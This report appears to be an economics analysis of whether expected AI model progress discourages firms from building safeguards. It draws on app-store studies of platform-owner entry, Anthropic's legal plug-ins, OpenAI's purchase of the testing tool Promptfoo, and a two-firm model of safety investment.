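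Company documents could fill some of the gaps. *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies* used ChatGPT to score managers' investment plans from what they said on conference calls. The scores predicted capital spending up to nine quarters ahead. A similar score could track plans for testing and monitoring alongside remarks about future models. But many specialist firms are too small to hold such calls, and a company may spend less on safety than its statements suggest.

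Expectations also need to vary for some reason unrelated to the firm's finances or customers. An unexpected delay to an announced model would be a useful source of such variation. After the delay, firms planning short-lived safeguards should become more willing to build them, while those planning durable ones should hardly react.

Researchers could also change expectations experimentally. In an experiment by Menon and Zhang, summarised in National Affairs' *real work*, 2,440 American adults were split into a control group and three groups that read that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of policies such as retraining. Firms may respond more. Baslandze and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Menkhoff in which giving firms information about AI's potential to raise productivity changed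 their beliefs and increased adoption. For safeguards, an experimenter could give randomly chosen managers a credible forecast of the next model's abilities, check that it changed their own forecasts, and follow their spending for a year. Only asking managers what they would do is cheaper, but they might overstate their commitment to safety.

To measure underinvestment as well as delay, the data would also have to record whether the tool was already in use, what harm it caused, and whether the expected model arrived and did the job.

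## What do software firms do when the platform owner may copy their product?

Apple built the functions of Watson, a search program from an outside developer, into its own search tool, Sherlock. Software developers now call this practice "Sherlocking". Watson's developer was a *complementor*, a firm whose product works on another company's platform and adds value to it. *Platform-owner entry* occurs when the company that owns the platform launches a competing product.

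Complementors, the firms that build products for another company's platform, have much the same problem as the discharge-summary company. Most of their costs are sunk before they make a sale, and they know that the platform owner may later give away something similar. They are better documented than firms that build safeguards, because app stores show month by month which apps developers have updated, repriced or withdrawn. Researchers can therefore see how thousands of products changed when a platform owner entered their market.

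### Threat and entry

Entry is the platform owner's launch of a rival product, and a threat of entry is a rise in the chance of that launch. A developer under threat has to decide whether to keep improving a product that may soon have a free competitor, and may learn something by waiting. After the launch, the developer no longer has a reason to wait and has to compete, specialise or leave.

Whether expected AI progress deters investment depends on how firms respond to the threat of competition. Most of the research instead measures what developers do after the platform owner enters their market, when a fall in effort may simply reflect lost sales. These studies can also understate the response to the threat. If developers cut back as soon as they suspect that Apple will release a competing product, some of the cut happens in the months before the launch, and a before-and-after comparison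 makes the effect look too small.

In theory, the threat that a platform owner will copy their product might or might not change what developers do. Moving programmers to another product is costly, and the money is wasted if the platform owner never enters the market. But a developer who starts early can spread the cost over time and get a head start in the next market. Wen and Zhu (2019) set out both views in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses* and tested which one fits app developers.

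### Android developers who saw Apple move first

Wen and Zhu needed a moment when Google, which owns the Android phone system, had become more likely to enter an app market but had not yet done so. They used Apple's app launches, because the two rivals often follow each other. When Apple launches a podcast app for iPhones, an Android podcast app has no new competitor, but its developer has reason to expect one from Google.

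The researchers identified 31 occasions from 2007 to 2015 when Apple began competing with iPhone developers. Google entered the same market in 84% of these cases, and Apple entered first in 80% of those. By these figures, when Apple entered a market that Google had not yet reached, Google followed about four times in five. Apple's entry was therefore a strong signal to Android developers that Google would enter too.

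Wen and Zhu had enough data to study three of these markets closely: flashlight apps, podcast apps and Guided Access, a feature that locks a phone to a single app. They used a *difference-in-differences* comparison, measuring how threatened developers' apps changed after Apple's move and subtracting the change in unaffected developers' apps in the same category. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

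Developers threatened by Google's entry cut innovation on the affected apps, as measured by updates, by 5.1% and raised prices by 1.8%. Both changes make sense for a product with a short future. When Google's entry was imminent, the developers also made 4% more updates to their other Android apps and introduced 3% to 10% more new ones.

Developers of popular apps instead increased innovation on the threatened apps by 7.8% and on their other apps by 15%. Wen and Zhu had predicted this, because having many users makes a developer a strong competitor if Google stays out of the market and an attractive company to buy if Google enters.

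This is the closest evidence available on expectations, since the developers changed course before they had a Google rival. Their effort on other apps rose, which fits the theory better than the alternative that developers who also sold on iPhones may have lost income to Apple's app and cut back for lack of money. Still, nobody asked the developers what they expected, and the evidence covers only three markets, one of which is flashlight apps. The average effect is also small, amounting to one fewer update for a developer who would have released 20.

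*How Do Complementors Respond to the Threat of Platform Owner Entry?* (2016), an earlier version of the study, separated developers' response to the threat of Google's entry from their response to the entry itself. Developers reduced their effort when the threat appeared and again after Google entered. In that version they raised prices only after entry, so the finding on prices is less settled than the finding on effort.

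Less effort by developers does not necessarily hurt users. Many of the threatened apps already had similar features, and Wen and Zhu point out that the threat may have spared developers some duplicated work. They call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous.

### What happened after 22 Apple launches

*Sherlocking* (Leyden 2026) studied actual entry on a much larger scale, covering 22 Apple launches between September 2016 and April 2021. Ten were separate apps, such as Translate and Measure. The other 12 were features Apple built into the iPhone's operating system, such as additions to its Notes and Health apps.

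Leyden identified the apps that competed with each Apple launch by comparing app descriptions. A language model converted each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar lists, and Leyden counted an app as a competitor if its list was close enough to the one for Apple's product. Similar apps on Google's store served as the comparison group, because Apple's launches changed nothing there directly. Leyden followed both groups from nine months before each launch to nine months after.

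The share of free apps in the whole sample fell by 17.7 percentage points over this period, but among apps on Apple's store, Leyden attributes a fall of only 5.8 points to Apple's entry.

After an Apple launch, about 22% fewer new apps appeared in the market. The number of new apps fell statistically significantly in 64% of the markets and rose significantly in 9%. The exit rate of existing apps did not change on average, but it rose significantly in 27% of the markets and fell significantly in 32%.

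Leyden suggests sunk costs as one possible reason developers stopped building new apps but kept their old ones. Similarly, the company won't build the hospital checker if suitable releases come too often, but once it has paid for the checker, it should keep it running however often they come, as long as upkeep costs less than the $2m a year the checker saves. The prospect of a better model therefore threatens safeguards that don't exist yet much more than those already built.

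Leyden found very little effect on quality. The chance that a developer updated an app in a given month rose by one percentage point from about 25%, a change indistinguishable from zero, and 86% of the markets showed no detectable effect. Average ratings rose by 0.03 stars across all markets. But when Leyden split the launches by type, the estimates were only about 0.01 for each type and no longer significant. The overall estimate should normally lie between the estimates for each type, so the rise in ratings is weak evidence of any effect on quality.

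Prices changed more, but mainly where Apple had built its product into the operating system:

| Effect of Apple's entry on rival apps | Feature built into the system | Separate app |
|---|---|---|
| Average price, existing apps | +$0.59 | +$0.05 |
| Share of existing apps that are free | −7.6 points | −0.1 points |
| Chance of an update in a given month | +2.4 points | 0.0 points |
| Average price, newly launched apps | +$0.41 | −$0.14 |

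Both price rises in the first column and the fall in free apps are clearly different from zero, but the changes in updates and the fall in new apps' prices are not. Existing apps' prices showed no significant change in three-quarters of the markets, so the price effect is concentrated in a few of them.

Leyden suggests that a free Apple product leads other firms to charge more because it attracts the users who care most about price, leaving those who are more willing to pay. A developer may also have kept an app free to build an audience it could charge later. Once Apple has taken the users who would have joined, the developer has more reason to charge existing users now. On this account, a built-in feature has a stronger effect because every user receives it with the next system update and can't remove it, while people have to choose to download a separate app.

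Apple had announced 18 of the 22 products in advance, typically three months before release. Leyden reran the analysis from the announcement date and got similar results. This makes it less likely that early reactions distorted the findings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a threat, because a product is almost certain to arrive once Apple has announced it.

### Why some developers work harder

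Other research has found that platform-owner entry leads to more innovation. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2016; final version 2018) studied Google's release of Google Photos in May 2015. It compared 1,266 photography apps with 5,700 entertainment apps from three months before the release to three months after. The monthly chance of a major update to a photography app rose by 9.6 percentage points relative to the entertainment apps, a very large increase given that the average across the whole sample was under 2%.

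Foerderer and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that developers were racing to keep up with Google. If so, their apps' ratings should have dropped first, and the developers with the largest drops should have made the most updates, but neither happened. The second was that publicity for Google Photos sent new users and feedback to other photography apps, which the researchers call an attention spillover. Photography apps did receive more reviews after the release, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect from 7.1 points to 4.5 in the version of the analysis that tested it. The researchers conclude that the second explanation is right, but the reviews don't prove it, because a major update can itself prompt people to write reviews.

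This result conflicts less with Wen and Zhu's than it appears to. Google did not announce Photos beforehand and had largely stayed out of its developers' markets until then, so the developers had little reason to hold back before the release. They were reacting to a product that was already out and heavily publicized, whereas a product that is only expected brings in no new users.

The option to sell elsewhere also matters. *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi, 2024) studies Apple's Files app, which organises documents on an iPhone. Apple announced it in June 2017 and released it that September. The researchers identified the 100 apps whose descriptions were most similar to that of Files, and separated developers who sold only on Apple's store from those who also sold on Google's.

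Developers who sold only on Apple's store increased their updates to the affected apps by 126%, but they had updated so rarely before that this was only about one extra update per app every ten months. Developers who sold on both Apple's and Google's stores did not update the affected apps more often on Apple's store, and they became 14% less likely to keep those apps available there. On Google's store, they increased their updates by 83% and also launched new apps. Developers who had never sold on Google's store would have had to learn different tools to move there, so it was easier for them to stay on Apple's store and compete.

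Two developers with apps on both stores explained their thinking in interviews. One recalled concluding, when Apple announced Files, that the work was "not worth it anymore". The other said that development stops being worthwhile once a developer knows Apple will soon follow. Both said unusually directly that an expected replacement deters investment, though they were looking back several years later. The monthly data only partly support them, because most of the changes came after the September release rather than the June announcement. Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi caution that developers may have started work in the summer that users didn't see until the autumn.

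When Microsoft and SanDisk launched similar products on Apple's store, other developers did not respond meaningfully. A platform owner has advantages that other large competitors lack, including control of the store's rankings and technical rules, and access to data on its rivals' customers.

Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, in *Do App Stores Impact Competition by Entering Their Own Markets?*, reached the most favourable conclusion about Apple. Their data included 30 apps by Apple and 114 by Google. After Apple launched an app, worldwide downloads of other apps in the same category rose by 7%, updates rose slightly, and about 20 more new apps entered the category. They found no significant effect of Apple's launches on downloads in the United States. Google's launches had no significant effect on downloads, updates or new apps, but the number of people using the larger apps in the category fell by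 5%.

This study's main weakness is that it uses the stores' own categories, which are very broad. Jamison and colleagues acknowledge that most apps in a category may not compete with the new one. An app that records lectures could gain from interest in Apple's podcast app without losing users to it. The broad categories probably explain much of the conflict with Leyden, who found fewer new apps among close competitors.

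Even among closer competitors, the degree of similarity to the platform owner's product seems to matter. In Leyden's data, apps that were only moderately similar to Apple's gained in ratings and user interest, while the most similar apps lost out. None of the apps was a near copy of Apple's product, so the data can't show what happens to near copies.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Choosing Product Space*, report a different pattern. They grouped apps by their descriptions and found that, on Apple's store, rival apps had more downloads if their group included an Apple app, especially if they resembled it. On Google's store, rivals had fewer downloads if their group included a Google app, again especially if they resembled it. Jamison and Yu suggest that Apple gains when any app makes an iPhone more appealing because it earns most of its money from devices, while Google depends on advertising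 and competes for users' attention.

Their result for Google depends on a statistical correction. Without it, rivals appear to get more downloads where Google has an app, perhaps because Google chooses markets that are already growing. To correct for this, they used competing apps' past ratings, updates and revenues to predict where Google would have an app. This works only if those past figures have no other link to current downloads. Leyden's comparison of the same market on two stores needs fewer such assumptions, so it is the better guide to what happens to Apple's closest competitors.

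### How Amazon chooses what to copy, and how Intel reassured its partners

A developer deciding whether to invest needs to know how likely the platform owner is to enter its market. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, measured this on Amazon, which sells products on its website alongside outside sellers. Over ten months, Amazon began selling 3% of the products in their sample that had previously come only from outside sellers. That is an arrival rate of about 0.04 a year, far too low to deter most investments. But Amazon favoured products with high sales and good reviews, so the risk was greatest for the sellers with the most to lose.

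After Amazon began selling the same items as outside sellers, demand for those items rose and shipping became cheaper, but the original sellers were less inclined to expand their business on the site. An important difference in an app store is that Apple's version of an app is never quite the same as a developer's.

Amazon was less likely to copy products that took a lot of effort to sell, such as those customers had many questions about before buying. If AI companies behave similarly, they would be less likely to copy a safeguard that depends on detailed knowledge of one hospital's records. Apple seems to choose differently. Leyden cites a 2026 study by Halckenhaeusser and others, which found that Apple tends to enter categories where users are dissatisfied and developers innovate little.

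Intel had to worry about scaring away the companies that made products for its chips. Nobody buys a processor without products that use it, and those companies had to spend heavily to make them. Gawer and Henderson traced Intel's strategy in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*. Intel entered some of the markets for these products and subsidised others. But it believed it lacked both the skills and the resources to enter them all, so it considered it critical to encourage many other firms to do so.

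A platform owner can easily promise not to compete with the firms that build on its platform and then break that promise. According to Zhu and Liu's summary, Intel competed with such a partner only when the product contained a new interface to Intel's platform, and it set up internal structures and processes to signal that it wanted its partners to make money. Earlier work by Gawer and Cusumano describes cases in which Intel entered its partners' markets because it was unhappy with their products and wanted to push them to improve. Intel's partners could therefore still face competition from it, but they had some idea of what would prompt it.

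Zhu and Liu argue that Intel held back because its partners, unlike most Amazon sellers, had to make large investments that were useful only with Intel's chips. By that reasoning, an AI company has a motive to reassure specialist firms if it needs them to build expensive safeguards around its model. Firms that build on a platform can also protect themselves. Foerderer and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Huang and others in which software firms used patents, copyrights and their own links to customers to do this.

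### From apps to safeguards

A model provider can compete with a specialist firm by launching a product for hospitals, much as Apple launched Files. But a better model can also make a safeguard unnecessary, even if no one at the provider was thinking about hospitals. Intel's solution doesn't help in the second case, because even a provider that promised not to sell a medication checker couldn't sensibly promise that its next model would still make the mistakes the checker catches.

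The specialist firm also has much less to lose than an app developer. The developer of a podcast app may lose customers when Apple releases a free one. But the discharge-summary company gets a better drafting tool when a new model makes fewer errors, and it may win customers and save the cost of the checker. It therefore has less reason to improve its checker than the developers of popular Android apps had to improve their apps. The finding that a platform owner's entry makes some firms work harder is thus the evidence least likely to apply to safeguards.

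App updates and ratings don't measure safety either. Foerderer and colleagues left bug fixes out of their count of major updates because they wanted to study new features. A developer who stopped fixing faults and added a photo filter every month would look more innovative by their measure. Leyden counted updates of every kind, but recorded only whether an app was updated each month, which doesn't distinguish a repaired fault from a new colour scheme. Ratings are limited too, because users can rate only what they notice, and omissions are easy to miss.

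New apps are a better analogue for safeguards that a company has yet to build, because both involve a large one-time cost. But Leyden's 22% fall in new apps doesn't imply 22% fewer safeguards, because it measures the response to a product that Apple had already released or announced. A checker also only has to prevent harm, not attract users as a new app does. Wen and Zhu's 5.1% figure does measure a response to expectations, but it concerns small improvements to existing apps.

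Their point about duplicated work may not apply to safeguards such as medication checkers. When a hundred developers offer flashlight apps, users lose little if one of them stops improving its app, because they can switch to another. A patient can't switch away from the company that supplies her hospital, so if it decides not to build a medication checker, the checkers built by five other companies don't help her.

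Threatened Android developers moved their spare effort to products that Google was not about to copy, which may be the most useful finding for safeguards. The discharge-summary company could similarly move its effort from correcting the current model's mistakes to building safeguards that will outlast that model. But the app developers moved to other things they could sell, and the company might likewise add features that hospitals will pay for.

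Such moves are harder when one model release affects many markets at once. Apple's launches affected one small market at a time, and a developer of document organisers could turn to games or to Android. A new general-purpose model may improve at reading medical notes, contracts and financial accounts on the same day, so a firm that switches from medicine to law may face the same threat there. Switching to another provider's model doesn't help much either if that provider's next release is expected to bring the same improvement.

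Researchers would have the same difficulty. Leyden could use Google's store to estimate what would have happened without Apple, but a release that affects every field at once leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers could still compare short-lived and durable safeguards within the same firm.

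## Are AI model companies taking over specialist products and safety tools?

In early 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each moved into a business that other firms had built around AI models. Anthropic released a free tool for routine legal work, a kind of product that specialist companies sell. OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a start-up whose software many companies use to test AI applications before release. Both moves resemble Apple's launches in the app stores, except that the products here included safeguards and tools for testing them.

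### Anthropic's legal plug-in

Claude Cowork is an AI agent for people who don't write code. A user gives it access to a folder and assigns it work, such as organising files or drafting a report. On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released 11 open-source plug-ins that adapt the agent to jobs such as sales, finance, legal review and biology research, according to Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026).

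According to unfilteredbits in *Claude Enters the Legal Market*, the legal plug-in has five commands. One compares a contract clause by clause with the company's playbook (its rules on which terms to accept) and suggests changes. Another labels non-disclosure agreements green if they are standard and can proceed, yellow if they have particular problems, and red if they need a full review.

That sorting is a simple domain-specific safeguard, because it determines which agreements a lawyer has to read closely. A company might once have paid a specialist firm to build it. Before relying on the free version, the company would need to know how often it puts a dangerous agreement in the green group.

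Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* quotes Damien Behan of the law firm Brodies, who describes the plug-in as effectively a set of prompts. Anyone can download them and use them with another company's model, and law firms were already writing similar ones. Michael Kennedy of Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says none of it was technically new. So contract-review prompts that a company had spent months writing lost much of their commercial value, even though no better model had come out.

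### What happened to the specialists' shares and spending

On Tuesday 3 February, four days after the plug-ins came out, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18%. RELX, the parent company of LexisNexis, fell by 14% and Wolters Kluwer by about 13%. Some investors blamed the plug-ins, according to *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), published by Reuters, which Thomson Reuters owns. But Thomson Reuters' shares had already lost about 22% in 2025, and shares in advertising companies also fell sharply that day, so the plug-ins probably added to an existing fear about AI.

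Three weeks later, Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to products such as DocuSign and LegalZoom, and Thomson Reuters' chief executive, Steve Hasker, joined a customer panel at the event. LexisNexis said the same day that it had built Anthropic's legal plug-in into its own AI product. Goodman reports that Thomson Reuters' shares rose 11% and RELX's 5.5%. Anthropic has also kept developing its own legal tools. It later released a wider set of plug-ins called Claude for Legal, which covers areas including employment, litigation and privacy, according to Einenlum's *Anthropic releases open-source legal workflow plugins for Claude AI*.

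Thomson Reuters' shares were down 33% for the year on 3 February and still down nearly 30% in early May, when Reuters (2026) reported that fears about Anthropic and other newcomers had hurt them. By mid-November the company's Canadian shares were down only about 15% for the year. Reuters (2026) attributed the shares' fall after the latest results to a different worry among some investors, that higher AI spending would reduce profits.

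Spending seems to have held up. In November 2025, before the plug-ins, Hasker said Thomson Reuters expected to spend more than $200m on generative AI in 2025 and again in 2026 (Marchese, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*). In August 2026 the company launched its own language model, Thomson, after spending about $40m over two years. The model is first being used to review documents (Nordqvist, 2026, *Thomson Reuters spends $40 million to build proprietary AI model*), so it overlaps with the plug-in. But it was not a response to the plug-in, because most of those two years came before the plug-in's release.

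Safeguards may account for only a small part of this money. Hasker told investors in May that lawyers and data scientists had spent "thousands of hours" since the previous July on CoCounsel Bench, a growing collection of model answers to real legal questions that the company uses to test its AI products (LSEG StreetEvents' *Q1 2026 Thomson Reuters Corp Earnings Call* (2026)). The discharge-summary company needs the same kind of test set, and the CoCounsel Bench team was still expanding theirs three months after the plug-ins came out. Hasker was promoting the company's products and didn't say how much the test set cost. But even 10,000 hours at $300 an hour would come to $3m, or 1.5% of a $200m budget, so the company could have abandoned or doubled the test set without visibly changing its AI spending.

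Thomson Reuters was not short of money either. In February it announced plans to return $1.2bn to shareholders, and in November it said it might buy back another $500m of shares. If it had cut its safeguards in 2026, a lack of money would probably not have been the reason.

### How to read an 18% fall

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over its whole life. The simplest way to value a share is to assume that its yearly dividend, D, will grow at a rate g forever, and to discount it at a rate r:

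price = D / (r − g)

If r is 8% and g is 4%, the share is worth 25 times its dividend. An 18% fall takes it to 20.5 times, which is what an investor would pay after lowering the growth forecast from 4% to 3.1%. These rates are illustrative, but a large fall in the share price can follow from a small cut in expected growth. Kennedy read the market this way, as a bet against the incumbents' future growth more than against their survival. The legal business has not slowed so far. Its revenue grew 9%, excluding currency effects and acquisitions, in both the first and third quarters of 2026, according to Thomson Reuters (2026) and the May call.

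An investor could also reach the lower price by keeping the growth forecast at 4% and adding a chance of about 0.9% a year (an arrival rate of 0.009) that the whole business disappears. That risk matters a great deal to a company that investors expect to last for decades, but hardly at all to a safeguard with a short life. If the hospital checker faces 0.4 suitable releases a year, adding 0.009 to that rate lowers its value to the firm from $4m to $3.93m. Conversely, a new model could make all of a company's prompts obsolete without affecting its share price, if the company could rewrite them cheaply.

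Investors' expectations may also differ from those of the managers who decide what to build. Hasker said publicly that some investors didn't understand Thomson Reuters' plans. A manager who fears a free rival might cut spending on checks, or increase it to justify a higher price. Hasker calls the company's products "fiduciary-grade", meaning accurate and accountable enough for work such as law, tax and audit, and says its own experts test them. The company therefore uses testing to sell its products, but that doesn't show whether it spends more or less on testing because of Anthropic.

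### OpenAI's purchase of a testing tool

Promptfoo's software automates the testing of AI applications. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026), a developer writes prompts, expected outputs and scoring rules. The software runs the prompts through one or more models and scores the results. The discharge company, for instance, could write a test case in which two notes disagree about an allergy, require the draft to flag the conflict, and rerun the test whenever a provider releases a new model.

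The software also simulates attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a document, hoping the AI will follow it. Other simulated attacks try to make the application leak private data or misuse the tools it controls.

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for creating and running AI agents in businesses. According to OpenAI (2026), Frontier would include security tests as standard, help developers find faults earlier, and keep records of tests for managers and regulators. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms.

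In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep the tool open source and to continue supporting other providers' models. They said that 130,000 developers used it each month and that its users included teams at more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies. In November 2026, the engineer Ganglani still listed Promptfoo among four popular open-source testing tools in the blog post *LLM Eval Frameworks Compared*, but warned that OpenAI's ownership had made its neutrality "a real question".

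If the discharge company uses Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic one, it relies on a tool owned by one of the sellers. OpenAI would find it hard to bias the scores unnoticed, because the code is public and the discharge company writes its own test cases. OpenAI could more easily let support for rival models fall behind, or reserve the best reporting features for Frontier's customers. Ganglani doesn't report that either has happened.

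OpenAI also announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Its rules for them cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). This arrangement preserves some independence in the testing of OpenAI's models, but it doesn't help a hospital find out whether its drafting tool misses blood thinners.

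Promptfoo's own tests can't do that either, unless someone supplies the cases. OpenAI bought a general tool for running tests, and doctors still have to specify what a safe summary contains. A free tool could make field-specific safeguards more attractive by lowering their cost. If it cut the cost of the hospital checker from $2m to $1.5m, the firm would build the checker at any arrival rate below about 1.2 a year, up from 0.9.

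### Will founders start new testing companies?

The prospect of a sale could encourage people to start companies that make safety tools. Suppose five such companies compete, and each expects a model provider to enter the market eventually, buy one of them for twice what it was worth just before, and put the other four out of business. Each founder would keep 40% of the company's value on average, a carry-over share of 0.4. With a discount rate of 10% and a 50% yearly rate of entry, a company that earns $1m a year would start out worth $2.5m. If the provider instead built its own tool and bought none of the companies, that company would be worth $1.67m.

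Users, by contrast, care whether they still have a good tool afterwards. They may benefit if the provider gives away its own version, even if all five founders lose everything. They may be worse off if the provider buys the best tool and neglects it, so a generous price for founders doesn't guarantee better protection for patients or customers.

The Promptfoo sale is only weak evidence of founders' motives. One founder started the tool on nights and weekends because nothing like it existed, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. The hope of a sale to OpenAI probably didn't matter much at that stage, though it may have mattered more to the investors who later put in $23.6m. One of them called Promptfoo "category-defining" when the sale was announced, but investors have a reason to praise a company they have just sold. Without a published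 price, other founders can't tell how well the sale paid.

A free tool built into a provider's platform could also discourage founders, because many customers won't pay for a separate one. At least one independent company, Confident AI, has continued to sell in this market. It makes the open-source testing tool DeepEval. YesPress' *Confident AI wants to be the Pytest for large language models* (2026), a promotional profile from July, says the company has seven or eight staff and a $2.2m seed round, and lists AstraZeneca and Microsoft among its customers. DeepEval is free, so giving away the basic tool doesn't rule out earning money from services around it. But one small company is too little evidence to tell whether investors have become more or less willing to fund AI testing since March. That would require comparing the number of new testing companies, and the money they raised, before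 and after the sale.

### Founders whose products the models overtook

In *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* (roughly, "Users and revenue, but AI apps still aren't a good business"), 祝 (2026) interviewed several founders in China for the business outlet LatePost. They describe what it is like to lose a product to the next model.

Zhang Jiayuan launched Devv Search, a search tool for programmers, in November 2023. Programmers were already asking ChatGPT for help, but it often made up answers and gave no sources. Devv searched technical websites and attached references programmers could check, so it was partly a safeguard against made-up answers. It earned several hundred thousand dollars in its first six months.

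Zhang planned to spend a year or two on search before writing code, but the search stage lasted half a year because models could soon write, edit and run code. Zhang had underestimated AI progress and built a search product that a better forecast might have ruled out, though its users benefited from checked references in the meantime. The company then spent about six months on a new product, which came out too late. A safeguard that takes as long to build could also come out too late.

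Another founder, unnamed in the article, raised more than $1m in December 2025 for a tool that turned plain-language requests into automated workflows. A month later "skills", packages of instructions that an AI agent can load for a particular job, started to become standard in agent products. At its peak the workflow tool brought in several hundred thousand dollars a month, and 70% to 80% of customers renewed. But investors had decided that skills would replace such tools, and the founder couldn't raise more money. The team has since moved over 90% of its resources to something else.

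This is stronger evidence than the share prices that expecting a replacement deters investment, because customers were still paying when the funding stopped. The expectation came from investors, so a firm may have to abandon a project that its managers still believe in. However, this is one founder's account, and the investors may have had other reasons. The tool was also for online shops and marketing teams, not for protecting people from harm.

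Money problems explain some of the other founders' difficulties. Kuse, which makes an AI workspace, deliberately slowed its growth in early 2026 because it had to pay for the computing behind each new user's trial credit, which was worth several dollars. A firm in that position might drop a safety check that requires a second model to read every draft, even if it expected no AI progress.

Kuse's founder, Wu Xiankun, also regrets choosing products based on what the model companies would not build. The team spent a long time on a new way to read PDFs before concluding that hardly anyone wanted it. A firm looking for safeguards that will outlast the next model could make the same mistake, although its incident records are a better guide to what hospitals need.

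People who have lost a product may understate what they could have done to save it, and founders whose products survived would give a different account. Also, most of these companies served consumers or ordinary offices, who can switch to a free chatbot in an afternoon.

### Specialists that kept growing

Several firms that serve lawyers and hospitals, including Thomson Reuters, grew over the same period. RELX's publishing company Elsevier announced in August that it was making an AI tool for clinical questions available to more than 1,500 American hospital sites (*Elsevier makes new Ask AI Feature in ClinicalKey available* (2026)). The tool bases its answers on Elsevier's own books, journals and guidelines. This information comes from Elsevier itself, and hospitals with access to the tool may not use it.

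Private investors stayed keen on legal AI despite the fall in share prices. Goodman reports that soon afterwards Harvey was in talks to raise $200m at a valuation of $11bn, and Legora $400m at $5bn to $6bn. Both build on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so their investors apparently did not expect the model providers to take the whole market.

Thomson Reuters attributes its growth to the serious consequences of mistakes in law and tax, to content that general models lack, and to its roughly 2,600 experts. In *Thomson Reuters bets more law firms will opt for custom AI* (Balakrishnan, 2026), Hasker also argues that law firms should worry about sharing confidential data, partly because a model maker might use it to compete with them. Hasker has an interest in giving this warning because he is selling an alternative, and Thomson Reuters has used Anthropic's software to rebuild its own legal agent.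 The claim about content is more credible, since independent tests also found that specialist legal tools kept a lead in access to trusted sources. But it suggests that customers are paying for the database, and a company can own a valuable database without testing its AI carefully.

LawFairy, an English start-up, has made a safeguard central to its product. On 24 February 2026, three weeks after the share falls, it became the second AI-based law firm regulated by the Solicitors Regulation Authority. Generative AI handles the conversation with the client, but fixed rules that the company checked in advance determine the legal outcome. If a case needs judgement, the system prepares a file for a traditional law firm. A more capable model might reason better than those rules, but LawFairy would presumably have to satisfy the regulator before letting the model decide cases.

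### What a study of provider entry could compare

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, predicted before these events that a few large companies would control general-purpose models and that newcomers would mostly build applications on top of them. They based this on complementary assets, the things a company needs besides an invention to profit from it. They list six, including safety procedures and the development of benchmarks. OpenAI's purchase of a testing company fits that reasoning. They also warn that concentrated control over models could weaken the incentive to innovate in applications, which would presumably include safeguards. But their forecast is based on earlier technologies and doesn't measure what firms did after a provider entered their market.

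The Cowork plug-ins could allow a better test than the release of a general model, which affects every field at once. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* shows that the first 11 plug-ins covered law, finance and biology research but not, for example, patient care or construction. Researchers could compare start-ups in the covered fields with start-ups elsewhere, before and after 30 January, on money raised, testing staff hired and updates to public testing code.

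The comparison would have flaws. Anthropic probably chose fields where demand was already growing, which would hide some of the damage to specialist firms there. It also released a new general model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 6 February, so researchers would have only a week to observe the plug-ins on their own. A hospital software company may also have seen what happened in law and assumed it would be next. If it cut back too, the difference between the two groups would understate the effect of the threat.

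## Who in the AI supply chain has a reason to pay for safety?

Model providers compete with specialist firms in some markets but more often supply them, and the safety of the finished product depends on both firms. A discharge summary may show the right dose because the provider trained its model to read tables carefully, because the specialist built a checker, or both. Each firm would rather the other paid for this work. Two recent papers model this problem and reach different conclusions about whether a safety rule aimed at the specialist could make the product less safe.

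### One provider and one specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game in which the two firms first agree how to split their revenue. The provider then brings its model to a safety level p, and the specialist adds q, so the finished product has a safety of p + q. Customers pay R for each unit of safety. The provider receives a share d of that revenue and the specialist receives the rest. Each firm's costs rise with the square of its own effort, so the first improvements are cheap and later ones cost more and more:

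Provider's profit = dR(p + q) − cp²

Specialist's profit = (1 − d)R(p + q) − eq²

Here c and e measure how expensive safety work is for each firm. The specialist moves last. An extra unit of q brings it (1 − d)R and costs it 2eq, so it stops when the two are equal:

q = (1 − d)R / 2e

The provider's level, p, does not appear in this formula. Customers pay the same for every unit of safety, and the specialist's costs depend only on how much it adds, so the specialist adds the same amount to a less safe model as to a safer one. The provider knows it can't change q, and its best level is p = dR / 2c.

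Suppose R is 4, the firms split revenue equally, and c and e are both 1. Each firm then receives 2 for every unit of safety. The provider raises the product's safety to 1, and the specialist raises it to 2. Each firm earns 4 and spends 1, for a profit of 3.

Both firms would earn more if each supplied 2 units. The product would reach 4, and each firm would make a profit of 4. But each firm pays the full cost of its own work and receives only half of the revenue from it. Promising to do more wouldn't help either, because once the provider has supplied 2 units, the specialist makes 4 if it keeps its promise and 5 if it adds only 1. The provider would then make only 2, so it has good reason not to trust the promise.

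All of this depends on customers paying for safety, which they can do only if they can recognise it. If hospitals noticed only half of any improvement and R fell to 2, both firms would halve their efforts and the product's safety would fall to 1.

### How a weak rule can backfire

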